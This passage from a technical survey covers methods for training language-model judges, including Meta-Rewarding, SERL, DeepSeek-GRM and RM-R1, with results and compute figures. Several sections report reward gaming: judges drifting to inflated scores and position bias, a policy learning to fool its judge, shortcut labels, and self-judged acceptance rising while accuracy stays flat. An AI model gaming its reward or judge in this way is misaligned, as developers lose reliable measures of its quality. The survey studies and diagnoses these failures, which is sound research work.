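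The larger FARE judge, FARE-20B, reached 64.3% position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, up from 59.4% for its open base model, gpt-oss-20B. The 70-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored 56.6%, below the base gpt-oss-20B, and GPT-5, a general model not specially trained as a judge, scored 84.9%. A developer starting today would get more from a current base model than from any of the 2024 training methods, and those methods may improve a model that already reasons well less than they improved Llama 3.

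## Meta-rewarding: a model that learns to judge from its own judgments

The training methods in the previous section check each verdict against a label. Two methods from 2024 use no labels for most of the training. In both, a single language model acts as policy and judge, writing answers, judging them and training on the results. In the earlier method, Self-Rewarding, the model trains on its own answers but not on its own judgments. Meta-Rewarding also has the model compare its judgments with one another and train on its preferences among them.

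### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began by training Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings of the answers. Open Assistant has no written judgments, so a language model wrote them, and Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Supervised training on the judging examples raised the model's pairwise agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%.

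After that, training used no new human data. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and judged each one three times. The judging prompt contained a rubric that awarded up to five points, one for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The average of the three scores was the answer's reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. Two rounds of training used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only good answers as training examples, but this did not help.

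The model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The agreement of its judgments with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although neither round of training contained any judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instructions for judging better.

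That gain was a small side effect. The judge had learned from labelled examples only at the start, and no later training aimed to correct its mistakes. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. If a judge favours long answers, every round of such a loop makes the answers longer, and the judge gets no feedback that length was the reason for their scores.

### One round of Meta-Rewarding

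Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that a judge that does not improve will soon stop helping the policy, or will reward it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. They gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which reads two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. All three roles use the same weights. (DeepSeek's meta reward model, which filters votes, and meta-verifiers that learn from human labels are different things, despite the similar names.)

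Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trained it on the judging examples from Self-Rewarding. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. A full round goes as follows:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judges each answer 11 times on the five-point rubric, and the average of the readable scores becomes the answer's score.
3. A good and a bad answer to each prompt form an answer pair.
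4. For each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores vary most goes to the meta-judge.
5. The meta-judge compares every two of that answer's 11 judgments, in both orders.
6. The judgments with the most and the least success in these contests form a judgment pair.
7. DPO trains the model on the answer pairs and the judgment pairs together.

Step 3 includes a control on length. Let S_max and S_min be the highest and lowest scores among the seven answers, and let ρ be a number between 0 and 1. Two groups of answers count as about equally good and about equally bad:

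good: score ≥ S_max − ρ · (S_max − S_min)

bad: score ≤ S_min + ρ · (S_max − S_min)

The chosen answer is the shortest in the good group, and the rejected one is the longest in the bad group. Suppose the scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and ρ is 0.32. The good group starts at 4.28, so a 600-character answer scoring 4.3 is chosen over a 1,500-character answer scoring 4.6. At ρ = 0, the choice depends only on the score. Wu and colleagues set ρ to 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the second and third, and 0.4 in the fourth. In the first round, they also limited chosen answers to 2,500 characters.

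The contests in steps 5 and 6 need a correction, because a meta-judge may favour whichever judgment it reads first. Wu and colleagues therefore weight each win by how rare wins in that position are. If the first position wins 60% of all contests, a win from there counts 0.4 and a win from the second position counts 0.6. Adding up the weighted wins of judgment m over judgment n gives B_mn. Each judgment then gets an Elo score ε, named after the rating system in chess, and the scores are the values that maximize

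Σ B_mn · log σ(ε_m − ε_n)

with the sum running over all pairs of judgments. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with judgments in place of answers. Because the meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments, Wu and colleagues discarded pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a length limit.

Suppose a model is asked why water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, and it answers, "Because the air pressure is lower there." One judgment gives this answer 5 points and calls it complete. Another gives it 3 and notes that it doesn't explain what pressure has to do with boiling. The rubric reserves the fifth point for expert, insightful answers, so the second judgment follows it more closely. If the meta-judge agrees, the second judgment can be used as the chosen text for DPO and the first as the rejected text, a choice that was based on a label in the previous section.

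### How many calls a round takes

The paper's settings imply the following numbers of generated texts per round. Wu and colleagues do not report the totals for judgments and meta-judgments, which are calculated here from those settings.

| Text | Calculation | Number per round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,000 prompts × 7 | 35,000 |
| Judgments | 35,000 answers × 11 | 385,000 |
| Meta-judgments | 5,000 answers × 55 pairs × 2 orders | up to 550,000 |

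The model thus writes up to 970,000 texts to obtain at most 10,000 training pairs. The actual numbers are slightly lower because duplicate answers and judgments without a readable score are discarded. With the Self-Rewarding settings of four answers per prompt and three judgments per answer, 5,000 prompts would require 80,000 texts.

A round generates so many texts mainly because it uses 11 judgments per answer. Wu and colleagues chose 11 because more judgments did not bring the average score closer to human rankings. But the number of meta-judgments grows roughly with the square of the number of judgments. With five judgments per answer, each prompt would need 20 meta-judgments instead of 110, and the whole round would shrink to 310,000 texts. The third and fourth rounds of the actual run had no meta-judging, so all four rounds together generated at most 2.78 million texts.

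### What improved

Wu and colleagues compared their method with Self-Rewarding, run from the same starting model with the same kind of length control. AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of harder requests, also judged by GPT-4. The last four rows show the model's performance as a judge.

| % | Start | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
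|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | 22.9 | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | 22.9 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 20.6 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | 20.6 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Agreement with GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding | 55.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
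| Agreement with GPT-4, Self-Rewarding | 55.8 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 62.8 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement with people, Self-Rewarding | 62.8 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

The answers clearly improved. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, four points above Self-Rewarding. On Arena-Hard, its lead over Self-Rewarding in the last round was only 1.8 points, and each score had a margin of error of about two points. Nearly half of the model's 8.5-point gain on Arena-Hard came from the supervised training on judging examples, which relied on human rankings. After one round, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.9% when the model's own judgments were used to pick the answer pairs, and 24.6% when Starling-RM-34B, a much larger external reward model, was used instead. Wu and colleagues suspect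 that Starling favoured long answers.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. For the GPT-4 rows in the table, the model ranked seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the model's first choice with its last. Meta-Rewarding was well ahead of Self-Rewarding after two rounds, but the two were level by the fourth. On a fixed set of 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, agreement was 56.0% at the start and 57.4% at the end, a difference that could easily be chance with so few pairs. Agreement with people peaked at 66.6% in the second round and then fell back to its starting level. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing difference between the model's own answers, on which it trained, and the human-written answers in the test.

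So it is unclear how much of the better writing came from better judging. The largest lead on AlpacaEval 2 appeared in the fourth round, two rounds after judge training had ended, when both methods agreed with GPT-4 equally often. The stronger length control in that round does not seem to explain the lead either, since increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 in Self-Rewarding raised its score only from 35.5% to 35.8%.

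### How the judging drifted

Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the first round, when the meta-judge compared two judgments with different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 97.7% of the time, almost regardless of the quality of the judgments.

If generous judgments win the meta-judge's comparisons, they become the chosen texts in DPO, and the judge learns to give higher scores. Two features of the design probably sped this up. The meta-judge compares judgments of the answers whose scores vary most, so the judgments usually differ in score. The training pair also consists of the best and worst of 11 judgments, which turns a mild preference in single comparisons into a strong one in the training data.

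After two rounds the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. This was a problem because when most answers score close to the maximum, their averages differ less and the choice between them depends more on chance. A uniform rise would have done no harm, since the answer pairs depend only on the order of the scores. The judge partly made up for the crowding near 5 by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. That may be why agreement with people was highest after the second round, even though that round's judgment pairs came from the badly biased meta-judge.

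The bias towards the first position grew too. Between judgments with the same score, the first one won 47.8% of contests in the first round and 87.7% in the second. The weights can't fix this. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first in both orders, each judgment gets one win of equal weight and the contest is a tie. This removes the false preference but doesn't show which judgment is better. Wu and colleagues name position bias as an obstacle to further improvement in the third round, and from then on they trained only on answer pairs.

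A developer who runs such a loop can detect both problems with very little extra work by recording in every round how often the higher score wins, how often the first position wins and how the judge's scores are distributed. These records reveal drift, but checking whether the judge's rankings are right requires a set of human-labeled comparisons kept out of training.

### What a loop without outside labels can correct

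A model's judgments of the same answer differ, partly because of noise. A judge may overlook a sentence in one attempt and notice it in the next, or write a critique that doesn't match its score. A meta-judge comparing two judgments can catch such slips, and training on its choices can make them rarer. It is much less likely to catch an error that the judge makes every time. If the model has learned the false explanation that water boils sooner on mountains because the air is colder, all 11 judgments will probably reward that answer, and the meta-judge, which has the same weights, will miss the error.

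In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler loop on mathematical problems, in which models train on rewards from their own outputs, for example by treating the most common of several answers as correct. They show that such rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it already favours. If the same holds for judging, a model that reaches the right verdict in seven of ten attempts would move towards ten of ten, and one that reaches it in three of ten would move towards none. At best, such training teaches the judge to give in one attempt the verdict that previously took a vote over many attempts.

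In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such reward they tested. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its correctness, and small training sets avoided the collapse. Their analysis excludes general self-rewarding methods, so it is only an analogy for meta-judges. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) adds that problems in a training set influence one another. Training without labels can push all of them in a shared direction unrelated to the task, and the resulting collapse grows with the size of the training set. A rule such as "the higher score wins" would be one such direction, since every prompt can reinforce it, whatever its topic.

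Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can diverge from their correctness. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained by DPO on those judgments. Zhou also checked the answers against the known results but did not use this check in training. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct results instead and kept everything else the same, the acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy.

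Zhou deliberately made the setting unfavourable by having the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned first and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. Still, developers often turn to a judge without labels because the task is hard for the model.

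Using a different model as the judge would help less than expected. Before training, Llama, Gemma and Qwen judges unanimously accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers. After training, they unanimously accepted 55%, although only the Qwen judge was used in training. Making the judge commit to its own solution before it assessed the answer did help. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its solution first. This method compares two final results, so it has no direct equivalent for essays.

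### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) still describes using language models as meta-judges as an emerging area. Later methods have mostly dropped the separate meta-judge and looked for another way to decide which judgments are good. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead had the model judge single steps of a solution, to make self-rewarding work in mathematics, where it had done poorly.

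The most direct successor is *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which moves the idea to online training. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares each pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgments. An answer's reward is based on its share of the wins, adjusted for length. A judgment earns +1 if its winner also ranks higher overall and −1 if it ranks lower. For example, if answers A, B, C and D win 9, 7, 5 and 3 comparisons, a judgment for C over A earns −1. GRPO trains the model on answers and judgments together, without a KL penalty.

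Starting from Qwen3-8B, SERL raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4% to 59.9%. It reached only 54.5% without the reward for judgments, which is stronger evidence that training the judge helps than the original Meta-Rewarding experiment provides. Ou and colleagues reran Meta-Rewarding on the same model, where it peaked at 54.7% after one round and fell back to 52.5% by the fourth. They left out the initial training on judging examples so that no human rankings entered the loop, and the gains may depend on that step more than the original paper suggests. Their rerun deserves some caution, though, because they developed SERL, a competing method.

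SERL avoids one form of the drift because its judge compares pairs of responses, so there are no scores to climb to the top of a scale. Without the alternating order, the judge came to favour the response in the second position. The judge's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.6, at which point about 80% of its judgments agreed with its own overall ranking. But the reward measures only this agreement, so a judge that consistently preferred flattery would earn the same reward. The training was also short, 48 steps in the published curves, so it is unknown whether the gains would last.

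*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model on a judge's answers to questions about its outputs, and the judge can be the model itself. The method works without labels for a while, but with prolonged training the model learns to fool the judge. Stopping early and mixing in a small number of true labels both help, and the paper recommends the method as a supplement to checkable rewards. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a program that verifies formal proofs as an outside check throughout. This settles what is correct, but only for problems that a developer can state in a machine-checkable form.

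Synthetic pairs, such as those made with distorted instructions, also remove the need for human labels. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, the model describes an image and then inserts errors into a description, such as a wrong number of storeys. For questions with short answers, the model's most common answer counts as right. A judgment enters the training set only if the verdict matches in both orders of the two responses. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers about images, rose from 38.3% to 53.8% over four rounds, dipping to 48.8% in the third. Progress then levelled off, without a collapse like the meta-judge's.

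*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept a judge improving for longer, alongside two models that train against each other. A challenger writes tasks that are hard for a solver, and the solver learns to answer them. The judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, since only the solver is trained to answer well. In the second, an answer that the models assemble from solved subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt. Progress stalled after about three rounds when the judge was frozen, but continued through all ten when the judge kept training. The final average on open-ended benchmarks was 20.8 with the trained judge, compared with 16.4 with the frozen one.

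These assumptions about which answer is better are not always right. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the pairs, it agreed with 88% of the solver-challenger pairs in the first round but only about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It agreed with just 21% of the subtask pairs in the first round, so most of those labels were initially wrong, and with 70% to 80% in later rounds. Each kind of pair therefore compensated for the other when the other was less reliable. Unlike the judges in the other methods, J-Zero's judge is a scalar model that started from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Chu and colleagues leave open how to make a generative judge improve in the same loop.

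## Online training: rewarding correct verdicts

A developer with labelled comparisons can also train the judge on them online, as the developers of J1 did with synthetic pairs. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose labelled comparisons.
2. Remove those that the judge always gets right.
3. Give the judge a cold start, which is supervised training on example judgments.
4. Let the current judge write a group of judgments for each comparison.
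5. Reward each judgment by a fixed rule.
6. Update the judge with GRPO and return to step 4.
7. Throughout the run, track accuracy, the length of the traces and the share of verdicts that the program can read.

DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which Liu, Wang and colleagues trained from Gemma-2-27B, is a good example because they also published results for versions with some parts left out.

### Principles and critiques

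A DeepSeek-GRM trace begins with principles, which are weighted criteria for the specific question. The judge then critiques every answer against these principles and scores each from 1 to 10. In one published example, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. The judge sets four criteria: the depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and appeal (20%). It gives the two answers 8 and 9, and the label also favours the answer with the 9. A scalar model built from the same base scored the other answer higher.

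Before training, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. GPT-4o wrote principles for the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench and scored the answers with them, and the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the right scores. The chat version of Gemma-2-27B was right on 59.1% of these comparisons without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with GPT-4o's filtered ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles before filtering (76.1% without them, 75.9% with them) and a little from the filtered ones (77.8%). The filter relied on the labels of the test comparisons, so no judge could reach the figures for filtered principles unaided, but the results suggest that better principles lead to better verdicts.

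Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write the principles as well. Every DeepSeek-GRM rollout contains its own principles, and GRPO applies the rollout's advantage to those tokens too, so principles that tend to lead to correct verdicts become more probable. EvalPlanner's loss did not directly teach the judge to plan better, because both judgments in a DPO pair shared the same plan.

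The full judge averaged 69.9 over the four benchmark scores, and a version without principles averaged 67.5. The trained judge's principles also worked for GPT-4o, which reached 78.1% on the difficult chat comparisons when it used them, slightly more than with the filtered principles.

### Choosing comparisons and removing the easy ones

The online stage used 237,000 examples from public sets such as UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2-Preference and MATH, and from DeepSeek's own data. Some contained a single answer to a checkable question, and the judge had to output 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. The MATH data also improved the judge's performance outside mathematics. When Liu and colleagues removed all of it and retrained the judge, the RewardBench score fell from 86.0% to 83.0%. Most of the loss was in difficult chat, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning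 fell only from 83.8% to 82.5%.

A reward for correct verdicts also rewards any shortcut that predicts the label. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a shortcut in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used set of comparisons. In about 30% of the set, all from one source, every rejected answer and no chosen answer contained a special marker that opens a conversation turn. A judge could earn the full reward on these comparisons by looking for the marker, so Chen and colleagues dropped the whole source. A developer can catch such problems by recording the reward separately for each source, since a source with a shortcut will reach near-perfect accuracy unusually early.

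The next step is to remove comparisons that are too easy to teach the judge anything. Liu and colleagues dropped those that a smaller model had judged correctly three times out of three. A comparison that the small model gets right 90% of the time has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being kept, and one that it gets right half the time has an 88% chance. Because the filter runs only once and uses a weaker model, the judge will still find some of the remaining comparisons easy, and more of them as it improves. The filter also keeps every comparison that the small model always gets wrong, including some that are mislabeled.

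Other developers filter more strictly. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an image judge that first learns from GPT-4o's traces and then trains with GRPO on examples it had reasoned about incorrectly. This focuses training on hard cases, but it also raises the proportion of mislabelled examples.

### The cold start and its hints

The cold start teaches the judge to write principles, critiques and readable scores. Liu and colleagues used 186,000 example judgments, which a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote in two ways. In unhinted sampling, the model judged each comparison three times without being told which answer was best. The researchers discarded wrong judgments, and they dropped the comparison if all three were right. In hinted sampling, the researchers told the model which answer was best. It judged the comparison once,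 and they kept the judgment if its scores matched the label.

Like writing traces backwards from the label, giving hints produces traces for comparisons that the model rarely gets right, and it has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues noticed that hinted critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. In the triangle problem, for example, a model told that the 76° solution is right can praise its clear steps without working out the angle.

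The cold start also included 1.07 million examples of general instructions, because the base model had not yet learned to follow them. The table gives the average benchmark score with different cold-start data, before and after online training.

| Cold-start data | Before online training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| No hinted judgments | 68.0 | – |
| No unhinted judgments | 67.4 | – |
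| No example judgments at all | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| No general instructions | 63.3 | – |

Hinted judgments helped despite the shortcuts, though unhinted ones helped more. Online training added 1.1 points after the full cold start and 2.6 points without any example judgments. Online training alone (68.7) did about as well as the example judgments alone (68.8), and combining them gained only a little more. Leaving out the general instructions caused a large loss, but this matters less to a developer whose starting model already follows instructions.

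Online training also brought uneven gains. After the full cold start, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.5% to 86.0% and on RMB, the benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 67.0% to 69.0%. On answers that can be checked for correctness, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 59.8%. When Liu and colleagues showed the judge a reference solution, it reached 91.6% on the same comparisons. The judge could evidently compare an answer with a known solution but had trouble finding the solution itself, and rewarding correct verdicts did little to improve that.

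### The reward rule and the KL penalty

A DeepSeek-GRM judgment receives +1 only if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, so ties and unreadable scores get −1, like wrong verdicts. This penalizes bad formatting even without a separate format reward. Training ran for 900 updates with groups of four rollouts and took 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

DeepSeek's other safeguard on format was a KL penalty, with β set to 0.08. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 and used no format reward. They had tried adding one and found no significant difference, because their judge had already learned the format in its cold start. A penalty as strong as DeepSeek's is therefore not always necessary. A developer can start with a weak penalty and raise it if the judge's format or its accuracy in some subject starts to decline.

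### Voting

To vote with DeepSeek-GRM, a developer samples several judgments of the same answers and adds up the scores. Liu and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers before each judgment, so that a preference for one position tends to cancel out. In their example, the answers are two JavaScript functions, and only the second is correct. The first judgment gives both functions 8. The other two give the first function 5 and 7, and the second 9 and 10. The totals are 20 and 27, so the vote picks the correct function even though one judgment was a tie.

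Adding up scores also makes ties rarer, because one judgment has only 10 possible scores, while the total of eight judgments has 73 possible values.

Liu and colleagues built a meta reward model, a scalar model that estimates whether a judgment is correct. They trained it on judgments that the labels had shown to be right or wrong. When it filters a vote, only the higher-scoring half of the judgments counts. In the JavaScript example, it scored the tied judgment at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7.

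| Judgments per comparison | Cold start only | After online training | After online training, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, most probable words | 68.8 | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled at random | 67.8 | 67.9 | – |
| 8, voting | 69.3 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32, voting | – | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first two rows differ in how the judge picks its words. It can always choose the most probable next token, or it can sample tokens according to their probabilities, as voting requires. Sampling lowers DeepSeek-GRM's score by two points. Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes add 3.1 points over a single sampled judgment. The gain is only 1.1 points over a single judgment that always uses the most probable token, which a developer could use instead of voting.

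Online training hardly changed the accuracy of a single random judgment (67.8 to 67.9), but it raised the accuracy of a vote over eight judgments by 1.3 points, so testing only single judgments would have missed most of the benefit. A likely explanation is that the judge's errors became more varied, so voting cancelled out more of them.

Filtering helped more than adding votes. Eight filtered judgments scored 72.0, while 32 unfiltered ones scored 71.0. With 32 judgments, keeping 8 scored 72.7, keeping 16 scored 72.8, and keeping only the top-rated one scored 71.5. The meta reward model is therefore better at discarding bad judgments than at finding the single best one.

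On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes, about the same as the 88.4% a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge scored with one judgment. But the larger model had no online training and a smaller cold start, so this does not prove that voting can replace model size. Voting also multiplies the compute used by a judge that Liu and colleagues already describe as far less efficient than a scalar model.

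### RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Models

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) and Chen and colleagues' RM-R1 both appeared a month after DeepSeek-GRM. Both are pairwise, so the judge picks one of two answers instead of scoring each. All three projects use GRPO and a reward of +1 or −1.

| | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 | Reward Reasoning Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma-2, before instruction training | Qwen2.5 chat models | Qwen models that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 |
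| Example judgments in the cold start | 186,000 | 8,700 | none |
| Comparisons for online training | 237,000 | 64,000 | about 420,000 |
| Rollouts per group | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| KL penalty (β) | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

RM-R1 prompts the judge to first classify the question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, the judge solves it and then compares the answers with its own solution. For a chat question, the judge writes weighted criteria, much like DeepSeek-GRM's principles, and explains why it chose them.

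The cold start used traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of these reached the wrong verdict, mostly on difficult chat comparisons. Chen and colleagues gave each incorrect trace and the right verdict to another model, o3, which wrote a corrected trace. The corrected traces are therefore hinted and carry the same risk of shortcuts as other hinted traces.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

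| Version | All | Chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8 | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.3 |
| Online training with a plain prompt | 89.5 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| + written criteria | 90.1 | 93.0 | 82.5 | 94.2 |
| + sorting the questions | 90.8 | 92.3 | 82.6 | 96.3 |
| + cold start | 91.4 | 95.3 | 83.1 | 95.2 |

They conclude from this that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. Yet online training with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and the cold start for only 0.6. The cold start mainly restored accuracy on ordinary chat, which online training had lowered, and it cost a point on reasoning. (RM-R1 calls training without a cold start "Cold Start RL", the opposite of the usual meaning.)

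The training curves of the 14-billion-parameter model are a better argument for the cold start. With a cold start, the reward rose smoothly throughout the run, whereas without one it dropped sharply near the end. The judges also used different criteria. In one example, where a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge without a cold start weighed relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and picked the longer list, which included symptoms that are not typical of the disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight and picked the other answer.

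*Reward Reasoning Model* skips the cold start because example traces for judging are not readily available. It describes the judge's reasoning as self-evolved, but the base models had already learned to reason from about 800,000 examples, many more than the 8,700 used for RM-R1. Chen and colleagues also tried skipping the cold start with the same kind of base model. At 32 billion parameters, their model averaged 81.5 over three benchmarks, about the same as a chat model with a cold start (81.2). At 7 billion, it averaged 69.2, clearly worse than the chat model's 73.9. A small reasoning model may therefore still need example judgments.

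*Reward Reasoning Model* also includes a control, a judge trained from the same base model and data to give verdicts without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored only slightly higher on RewardBench overall, 91.2% to 90.4%. It did better on reasoning comparisons (98.3% to 90.9%) but worse on difficult chat (81.1% to 85.1%). A developer who mostly needs to judge chat should run the same control before choosing a judge that writes long reasoning traces.

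### How long the traces should be

RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Models can write up to 8,192 tokens per judgment, and both became more accurate when allowed more tokens. Chen and colleagues trained separate RM-R1 judges with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested each at its own limit. The developers of the Reward Reasoning Models instead cut off the thinking of already trained judges at various points, then allowed 100 more tokens for the verdict. Longer thinking improved accuracy at all three model sizes.

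Even so, traces need not grow during training. DeepSeek-GRM's traces grew longer mainly on reasoning comparisons, hardly changed on chat, and became slightly shorter on safety. After its cold start, RM-R1's traces shortened and then lengthened again. Without the cold start, they grew steadily until the run became unstable.

Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, as a judge on a sample of 300 comparisons, where it wrote far longer traces than DeepSeek-GRM. It scored 95.6% on reasoning, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, but it was worse overall, with 84.9% compared with 86.0%. Longer traces help when a question requires reasoning, so a developer should plot trace length separately for each type of question and compare it with accuracy on that type.

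### Group size

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested how group size affects a judge of stories. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote traces for every pair in both orders. For the cold start, Li and colleagues used the roughly 1,400 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters both times. They used the rest for online training, along with new pairs on which several strong models agreed in both orders.

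Accuracy on new stories improved as the group grew from 4 to 16 rollouts, but only slightly beyond 8, the size Li and colleagues chose. With groups of 8, online training raised accuracy from 58.2% to 64.5% for their 7-billion-parameter judge and from 63.1% to 68.3% for their 32-billion-parameter judge. The test set has only 500 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about four points, and small differences between group sizes could be chance.

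Larger groups make the group's average reward a steadier baseline. They are also less likely to contain only right or only wrong verdicts, in which case GRPO gets no signal from the group. How much this second benefit matters depends on how often the judge is right about a comparison. The table shows the share of groups without signal.

| Judge is right | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
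| two times in three | 21% | 4% | 0.2% |
| nine times in ten | 66% | 43% | 19% |

Going from 8 to 16 rollouts doubles the compute needed for each comparison, but if the judge is right two times in three, it gives few additional groups a mix of right and wrong verdicts to learn from. Larger groups help far more often when the judge is usually right, though removing easy comparisons takes less compute.

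This problem appears in the logs as a growing share of groups with identical rewards, while accuracy on held-out comparisons stops improving. The KL penalty still acts on these groups and pulls the judge back towards its starting point, so a strong penalty could make the judge lose some of what it has learned.

Li and colleagues change the reward so that groups whose verdicts are all right or all wrong still affect training. They measure how uncertain the judge was while it wrote each judgment. A right verdict scores 1.5 if the judge was uncertain and 0.5 if it was confident. A wrong verdict scores −1 if the judge was uncertain and −1.5 if it was confident. This penalizes confident mistakes more, but it can also make wrong verdicts more probable. In a group of eight wrong verdicts, half of them confident, the average reward is −1.25, so training makes the uncertain ones more probable because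 they score above average. Likewise, in a group of right verdicts, the confident ones become less probable. Li and colleagues report steadier training with these weights, but their comparison comes from the model that writes the stories, so it is unclear how much the weights helped the judge.

### Other failures and how they show in the logs

With rewards of +1 and −1, an average reward of 0.5 means that 75% of the verdicts are right. That figure applies only to the training comparisons. The average reward of Li and colleagues' largest judge rose to about 1.0, so nearly all its training verdicts were right, yet it agreed with the screenwriters on only 68.3% of new pairs. Some of this gap is expected, because the training set included pairs on which strong models already agreed. Still, a developer needs held-out comparisons to know whether the judge is improving.

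In **format collapse**, the judge stops producing verdicts that the program can read. An unreadable verdict receives the same −1 as a wrong one, so the developer cannot tell them apart from the reward curve alone and has to log the share of unreadable verdicts separately. It is also useful to log the share of traces that reach the length limit, since a trace cut off there has no verdict. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting in their unstable run, but traces that had grown too long could produce the same sudden drop in reward.

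A separate penalty for bad format makes the problem easier to correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* sets the reward to −1 for an unreadable verdict, 0 for a wrong one and at least 1 for a right one. But if six of eight rollouts are wrong but readable and two are unreadable, the six get an advantage of +0.58, so the judge learns the format and also becomes more likely to repeat a wrong verdict.

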